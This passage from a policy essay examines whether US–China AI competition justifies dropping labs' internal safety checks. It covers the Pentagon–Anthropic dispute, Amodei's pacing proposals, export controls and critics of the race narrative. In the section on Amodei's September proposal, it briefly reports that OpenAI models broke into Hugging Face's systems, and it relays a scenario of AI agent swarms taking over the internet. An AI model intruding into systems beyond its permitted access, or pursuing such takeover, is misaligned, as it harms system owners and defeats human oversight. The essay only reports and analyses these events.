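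Some officials also saw the contest in a way that makes a few months matter less. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", while another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. In a contest for customers, a lab whose release is delayed for a month by a committee may lose some sales, and customers who adopt a Chinese system may be slow to switch back. That harm is real but far smaller than losing a war. The claim that months could decide everything depends on AI rapidly improving itself, so officials who reject the prospect of rapid self-improvement cannot rely on that claim.

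In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri objects that people who would deregulate to beat China assume too much about both technological leads and rules. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He argues that extending a lead that disappears so quickly is not worth giving up lasting safeguards. Aschenbrenner could reply that better security would make American leads last longer. But labs can improve their security while keeping a trust or a safety committee.

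Abiri also questions whether regulation slows developers at all, and suggests that clear rules can help them by reducing uncertainty. His evidence concerns regulation, so it cannot show that internal checks are harmless. But the claim that internal checks are harmful needs evidence too. Aschenbrenner, Andreessen, Sacks and the White House explain why delay could be dangerous, but none of them shows that a charity, trust or committee has caused a delay large enough to matter.

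People who worry about China also consider much longer delays than a safety review would cause. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible national effort, warns that components from existing supply chains could let China spy on or sabotage American data centres. It estimates that moving production to the United States would take years, and says the country may not have that long. Someone who would consider waiting years for trustworthy components cannot dismiss a safety review merely because it takes time.

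### Who should have the final say

Aschenbrenner's direct argument against internal checks is about who should have authority over superintelligence. He predicted that the government would take charge of developing it by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and that the leading labs would merge. He argued that the country could not have "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button", because superintelligence would be a weapon and democratic societies have already decided that elected governments should control the military.

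The argument that private checks weaken America against China has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and Congress can refuse to fund a president's plans. But Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so citizens who think they have misjudged the threat from China cannot vote them out. The government also has secret information about foreign militaries that a trustee may never see. If the leading American labs merged, a private body that could stop the combined project could stop the entire American effort, because no other leading American lab would remain.

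Aschenbrenner objected to private executives as strongly as to private boards. He feared that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He admitted he was not confident the government would run the project competently, but thought the alternative was worse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

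In 2026 the question of authority became a legal dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human control, and for mass surveillance of Americans.

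Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events in the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, as the Defense Department set its AI strategy for the year, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

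NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who had the right to decide how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract, while the department did not want a supplier to set limits on lawful military action.

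On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Judge Rita Lin describes these measures in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 6 March, Hegseth's department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department relied on a rarely used security law, although it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the law blog Notice & Comment pointed out.

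Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeals court brief that the government had made two designations under different laws. The company challenged them separately, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
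| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation while the case continued | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Lin called the government's record slim and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Krumins and Ligon's summary of the decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already suggested that the model's unpredictability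 and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

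Officials seldom mentioned China in their case against Anthropic. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that they cited national security when they rejected any restrictions, and Trump accused the company of trying to dictate military policy. In April, appeals judges refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that they weighed Anthropic's possible financial losses against the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during "an active military conflict". That phrase refers to fighting already under way, not to long-term competition with China.

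The dispute can still support an argument about China. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Commanders preparing for a war with China would have good reason to want that uncertainty removed. But the designation also had a military drawback, because it required the department to stop using Claude, which it had relied on since 2024. If Claude was useful enough to matter against China, losing it would weaken the American position.

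The dispute is also poor evidence about internal checks. The limits were company policy, written into Anthropic's contracts, and its chief executive dealt with Hegseth. There is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote the limits, ordered the company to keep them or had to approve the refusal. The trust may have had indirect influence through the directors it elects. But a company without a trust could have put the same prohibitions in its contracts, and dissolving Anthropic's trust would not have given the Pentagon the contract term it wanted.

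Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. The government, in turn, can buy its AI elsewhere when it dislikes a supplier's terms. The ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors is harder to justify, because the military can choose its own tools without the power to cut a supplier off from unrelated customers. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, so people with long experience of military command evidently disagreed about whether national security required the designation.

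The argument about authority also supports limits on the government. Aschenbrenner trusts the state with dangerous weapons because courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain it. A contract that permits "any lawful use" relies on those restraints being adequate. If Congress has passed no law on a use of autonomous weapons, the contract leaves the decision to the defence secretary. Someone who wants the public to decide has reason to ask Congress for such a law, whatever they think of Anthropic's right to set its own terms. Dissolving Anthropic's trust would not give the public that decision, because the public did not elect the company's founders or stockholders either.

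## The case for keeping the checks and protecting the lead by other means

Someone can regard China as a serious rival and still want American labs to keep their trusts and committees. On this view, the government can protect the lead without hurrying the labs, by making it harder for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips or to steal and copy American models, and easier for American companies to build data centres. If those measures add months to the lead, giving a safety committee a few weeks would use up only part of that gain.

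Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has developed the best-known version of this reasoning. He applies it to the speed of AI development in general, not to corporate governance, but it also covers delays that a board or committee imposes.

### From the entente to a lead that can be spent

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed what he called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use its advantage to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The proposal already relied on export controls, but it treated speed as part of the strategy and did not suggest that the coalition use its advantage to proceed more cautiously.

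Amodei kept to this combination in January 2025. He and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, called for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls" in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). Weeks later DeepSeek released R1, and many people concluded that China could build good models cheaply. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that they had misunderstood, because the cost of building AI had been falling for years. This matters to his position because export controls would be much less effective if China had found a way to do without large numbers of advanced chips.

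In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei still said that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he now argued that democracies could hold those countries back by denying them chips, and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

By June, Amodei wanted more than voluntary care and proposed binding technical tests for frontier models, like those that aircraft must pass. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic also said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Amodei's view of China had changed much less. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still saw cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, closed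 off from autocracies by export controls.

### How the arithmetic works

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and China keeps advancing at the same rate. If American labs take three extra months for safety work, the lead falls to five months. Any further delay would reduce it below five months unless something widened the lead first.

Export controls can slow Chinese labs down, which is better than restoring a few months of the American lead once. If a chip shortage makes Chinese labs spend fifteen months on work that would otherwise take twelve, American labs can also spend fifteen months on it without losing any of their lead. They could keep up this slower pace for as long as the shortage lasted.

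A Chinese developer that trains its models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, depends on American models for part of its progress. If American labs slow down, the developer has less to copy, so the American lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay.

The risk of theft also weakens the case for haste. If Chinese spies can steal a lab's newest model soon after the lab finishes it, finishing a month early also gives China the model a month early. In that case, better security might protect more of the lead than a faster schedule would.

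### The means of protecting the lead

Supporters of this position give most weight to compute. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. It credits the democracies' large advantage in compute to their own innovation and to export controls, and says their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, wants the most capable computing infrastructure to stay under American control while partner countries receive enough for less advanced work.

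Domestic data centers also need electricity. OpenAI told the White House that new transmission lines could take ten years or more, so a lab might gain far more time from faster permits than from abolishing a committee whose review takes a month. Congress and utilities can speed up construction without changing how labs are governed.

The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative critique, objects that smugglers still get chips into China, that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and that China can steal the models. Distillation is also difficult to stop, since a developer can collect a model's outputs by posing as an ordinary customer. These are good reasons to doubt that the controls will add any particular number of months to the American lead, but controls that can be partly evaded can still slow a rival. The case for keeping the checks depends on the controls making up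 for whatever delay the checks cause, and that delay may be small.

Politicians can also loosen the controls. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed some of its restrictions on chips, which former officials from Trump's first term called a "strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). A lab cannot count on having time for checks if the government may let China buy the chips it needs to catch up.

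### Amodei's proposal of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

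In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for going further than he had before. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

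His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government's help where antitrust law stood in the way.
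3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators can report a problem but cannot hold back a model or dismiss a director, so they are not an internal check. They could still make the existing checks more useful, because part-time overseers who depend on executives for information may not learn about a problem in time.

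Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He believed an extra year or two of work on keeping AI under human control, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

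According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei answered the objection about China by arguing that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expected those projects to take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and thought that if they escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

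To protect the lead in the meantime, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Patriot Post adds that he wanted tighter security around the newest models. He hoped these measures would give the United States time to negotiate from strength. Any agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

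Amodei wants more time than he thinks the democracies can spare. He hopes for an extra year or two, but most estimates put the American lead at months. Under his own limit, the democracies could not take a full extra year unless export controls slowed China considerably or China agreed to slow down too. His plan therefore relies on its third step as well as the first two.

### What the other labs endorsed

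Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He did not mention China, chips or a limit on the speed of research.

Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Patriot Post reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed Altman in accepting outside evaluators. Neither report indicates that Musk or Hassabis endorsed Amodei's export controls or offered to slow down before a competitor did.

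Agreement on the word "pacing" also left its meaning open. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asked whether it should refer to a model's abilities, the computing power a lab spends on research, or how the lab divides its resources between selling current models and developing new ones. He had heard little detailed discussion of this from the rest of the industry. Until the meaning was settled, a lab could accept evaluators and still continue at full speed.

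Many employees at frontier labs wanted more than their employers had promised, and nearly 1,400 signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist also said that no lab understood how to control AI well enough to continue at maximum speed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg had taken the opposite view in August, warning that any policy that slowed American model releases by even a month "could add significant risk to American leadership". His warning is close to the rivalry argument, though he was discussing policy and Meta has no internal check to remove. He also overlooked the difference between delaying a release and delaying research.

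### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump dismissed the proposal the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed the calls for them on "negative forces", who he said were warning of things that would not happen.

Amodei also wants the United States to win, and he proposes slowing down only while it remains ahead. Trump's answer leaves out that condition, on which the plan depends. To refute the plan, Trump would have needed to argue that the lead was too short to allow a slowdown, or that safety work was not worth the time. His claim that the dangers will not happen is a version of the second argument, but he gave no reason for it.

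David Sacks argued more narrowly that labs could slow down voluntarily, but that the government should not protect them from antitrust law if they agreed to do it together. Such an agreement can look like a cartel, because competitors that restrict what they produce may also raise prices. But under Sacks's position, the first lab to slow down would bear the whole commercial cost. His position also leaves room for internal checks, since a trust or committee can restrain its own lab without an agreement with a competitor.

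The Chinese government was no more receptive. Its foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips, computing power and models.

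Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thought China's answer reflected its current relations with the United States and might change as Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. That is plausible, but it would not help an American lab that had to decide how long to wait before the change came.

### "A gift to China"

Critics gave several reasons for thinking Amodei's plan would help China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that a country could win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, that everyone else builds on. He thought the plan threatened both routes. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that someone must always be able to withdraw a dangerous model would effectively prohibit the most capable open-weight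 models. China already led this market, he wrote, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

Leavy identifies a real cost of mandatory controls on release, but that cost has less to do with internal checks. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models without releasing their weights, and dissolving its trust would not by itself change that.

The Patriot Post makes a stronger objection, that the United States would have to hold back before it knew China would do the same. Amodei's limit reduces this risk, because American labs could speed up again if China came too close. But they would need to know how close China was, and Chinese developers may have models they have not released. The safe delay is therefore shorter than the lead measured from public models.

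Bauschard questions whether a single number can describe the lead. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. He argues that a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as launch a cyberattack that its opponent cannot detect or recover from. On that view, a month's delay might have no strategic importance for a chatbot but could be serious for software that defends power stations. Such differences are easier to take into account when a committee examines models individually than under a general instruction to hurry.

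### How much of the lead pacing would use

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to develop the next ones.

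Amodei answered the worry about China only briefly in his second "Pacing the Frontier" essay. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei supported the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz agreed with him on all of this.

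Anthropic itself also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects of such measures.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
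|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These figures are medians from wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

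The estimates suggest that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. Researchers can do other work while a pretraining run waits, so a six-week delay to the run hardly slows them. A waiting period keeps them from using their best model, and the loss grows because each model helps to build the next. If the American lead were six months and China did not slow down, the 60–90 day rule would leave only one to two and a half months of it by the time AI could do most office work, while the 14-day rule would leave about five months.

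A safety committee that delays a public release for a month, while the lab's researchers go on using the model, probably falls at the low end of this range. A committee that also stopped the researchers from using it would slow the lab much more. But the stricter delay may also be more valuable, because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released. Delaying only the public release does less about the danger that most worried Amodei.

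Lifland thinks even the longer waiting period is far too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States has, and that it therefore needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Even this much more cautious plan treats the lead as a limited amount of time that can be used for caution.

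### Does Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone concede the argument?

In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access, but Amodei left limits on the speed of development to agreements among labs and governments. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A supporter of the rivalry argument could say that Anthropic has conceded the main point, that a lab will lose if it restrains itself while others do not.

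Amodei has conceded that it matters who leads and that there is a limit to how long the democracies can delay. But a lab that slows down alone loses ground first to other American labs, so Anthropic's reluctance to do so is better evidence of commercial pressure than of danger from China. Anthropic was also not entirely reluctant, as the two November measures show. Amodei says that it has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission.

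The concession does weaken the case for the checks as protection. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI does not, the public still faces the risks of OpenAI's models. The position works best when a rule binds every American lab and internal checks make each lab follow it. Without such a rule, the checks do little to set the country back, but they can also do only a little to slow frontier development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. This supports public regulation, but until that regulation exists, it hardly justifies abolishing the few private bodies that can overrule a chief executive.

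### Do export controls provoke the race?

The plan could backfire if the measures that protect the lead also make China race harder. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting a cold war while denying it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy shifted from preventing anyone from misusing AI to slowing China in particular, which led to the sweeping export controls of October 2022.

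Bauschard cites a more alarming possibility from a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. But in this scenario an overwhelming American lead would provoke China no matter how the United States had obtained it, and a lead won by abolishing safety committees would arrive sooner.

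There is some evidence of resentment inside Chinese labs. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu complained that other companies would build the technology, and end his career, even if he stopped. He was not objecting to chip controls, and what one engineer writes on a blog cannot show what the Chinese government would do without those controls.

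Events since 2025 do not settle the matter either. The United States loosened some chip controls that year, and Beijing still rejected a slowdown in 2026, though it was responding to an essay that called for tighter controls. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their talks that September to define urgent safety concerns and share research. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so controls have evidently not ruled out limited cooperation.

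A full agreement on pacing would be harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, and to give up that threat in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. A restriction is useful in such a bargain only if the United States is willing to ease it. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks, and he has not explained what China would gain by agreeing to slow down while it is behind.

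## The case that the rivalry is a pretext

Some critics suspect that American technology companies warn about China mainly because the warnings are effective, whereas supporters of the rivalry argument and defenders of the checks both take the warnings at face value. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece on a progressive news site, argues that the government and large technology companies use fear of China to win over Americans who are critical of the AI building boom. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

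These critics make two claims. The first is that companies would want public money and freedom from oversight even if China had no AI industry. The second is that China is not racing in the way the companies describe. Proving one claim does not prove the other, because a company's sincerity does not determine whether it is right about China.

### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017, when OpenAI was still a charity, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

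China did announce that year that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but that is an industrial goal, not a crash programme to build AGI. Transformer found that even by 2026 the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state effort of that kind would need. OpenAI got its billions from private investors instead. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as a sign of how far the idea of a race had spread.

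This is the critics' best example, because Altman made a specific claim and used it to ask for money, and the claim has not been borne out. The example's weakness is that it depends on what officials told a magazine years later.

### Facebook's warning about a breakup

Mark Zuckerberg made a vaguer version of this argument in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if Congress restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

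His prepared notes, which an Associated Press photographer captured, went further. If a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, he could answer that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar argument in 2019, saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies.

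Tim Wu, a law professor who wanted the government to break up Facebook, replied in The New York Times in December 2018. He thought Facebook was asking to be a national champion, a company that a government protects at home so it can win abroad. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japan backed such champions in computing, while American antitrust officials pursued IBM and AT&T. Wu argued that this pressure made room for new American companies, which later led the world in personal computers, software and the internet.

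Nobody can say whether Zuckerberg was right about a breakup, because none took place. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. Zuckerberg was right that a Chinese rival was coming. TikTok won so many users that the judge relied on it in finding that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had no monopoly. But TikTok grew while Facebook still owned Instagram and WhatsApp, so Facebook's size did not keep it out.

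The warning about facial recognition looks weaker in hindsight. Facebook's chief executive had presented the technology as a contest with China, but the company voluntarily shut down its own system in 2021, citing public concern and unclear rules.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that people use the AI race in the same way in disputes over antitrust, data privacy and government support for AI. Antitrust is the closest precedent for the rivalry argument, because there too a company asks the public to accept concentrated private power at home so that a foreign rival does not win.

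### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, follow a written safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funded a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

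OpenAI came out against the bill that August. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision in only fifteen months. By May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", in testimony that Abiri quotes. The change looks opportunistic, though a person can favour regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Anthropic, which takes competition with China at least as seriously, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so a lab could fear China without opposing the bill.

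Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The website's prediction was therefore never tested, but the veto did not protect the American lead, which looked much shorter after DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's research on the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has been writing about the race since 2018, when he and the philosopher Stephen Cave published a paper separating the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their warning and adds that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that China had announced ambitious goals, and they did not accuse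 companies of inventing the competition.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", was blunter, calling it a fiction that the United States and China are already racing each other towards AI that would give the winner a lasting advantage. The paper examined the idea, which Aschenbrenner shares, that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain such an advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will make this possible at some point.

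Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same case for a wider audience in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. He called the race to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative", and he thinks American companies are racing but China is not. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese officials believe that Americans are racing to dominate them, they may start racing too. Other writers at Cambridge share the worry, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A little direct evidence supports it. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the White House's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard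 to argue for safety guardrails in China.

### "When the chips are down"

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed the most detailed study of who has promoted the race and what they wanted. They trace how the technology industry has used the race to promote policies on export controls, military work and regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the study, follows the story from China's 2017 plan through the Biden and Trump administrations. Its evidence includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, Chinese policy documents, political donations and the careers of officials.

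Lu's examples show how many different requests the same rival can support.

| Who | Argument | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts, including one for $249 million in 2022 |
| Palantir | Either America would own AI or China and Russia would | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion |
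| Anthropic | China could surpass the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls | More customers for its chips |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta |
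| Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would help China gain "global AI superiority" | The election of candidates who support the AI industry | Fewer rules for AI companies |

Anthropic and Nvidia reached opposite conclusions about chip export controls, and each conclusion suited the company that reached it. Both wanted America to win, so that aim cannot explain their disagreement. They disagreed about how the controls would affect China, which people can investigate without deciding who is sincere. People can also investigate whether a lab must dissolve its governance trust to beat China without deciding whether the lab is sincere.

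Lu's article does not show how often companies lobbied without mentioning China, or whether mentioning it changed any votes. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) offers some evidence about whom the Senate hears from, based on six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and participants dismissed other approaches to governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

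Robert Wright, a journalist who had long suspected opportunism, ran a rough test in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* (2025). He reasoned that if companies talk about China in order to lobby, those that stress it most should also ask for the most. He gave ChatGPT the proposals that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had submitted for the AI Action Plan and asked it to rank the companies on both measures. OpenAI came first on both. The second places fitted the prediction less closely, though Wright thought they supported his view that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more sincere about China than Altman.

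The test provides only weak evidence. With only three companies, the same one would top both lists a third of the time by chance. A company that sincerely feared China would also ask for more help against it, so even a perfect match between the lists would not show opportunism.

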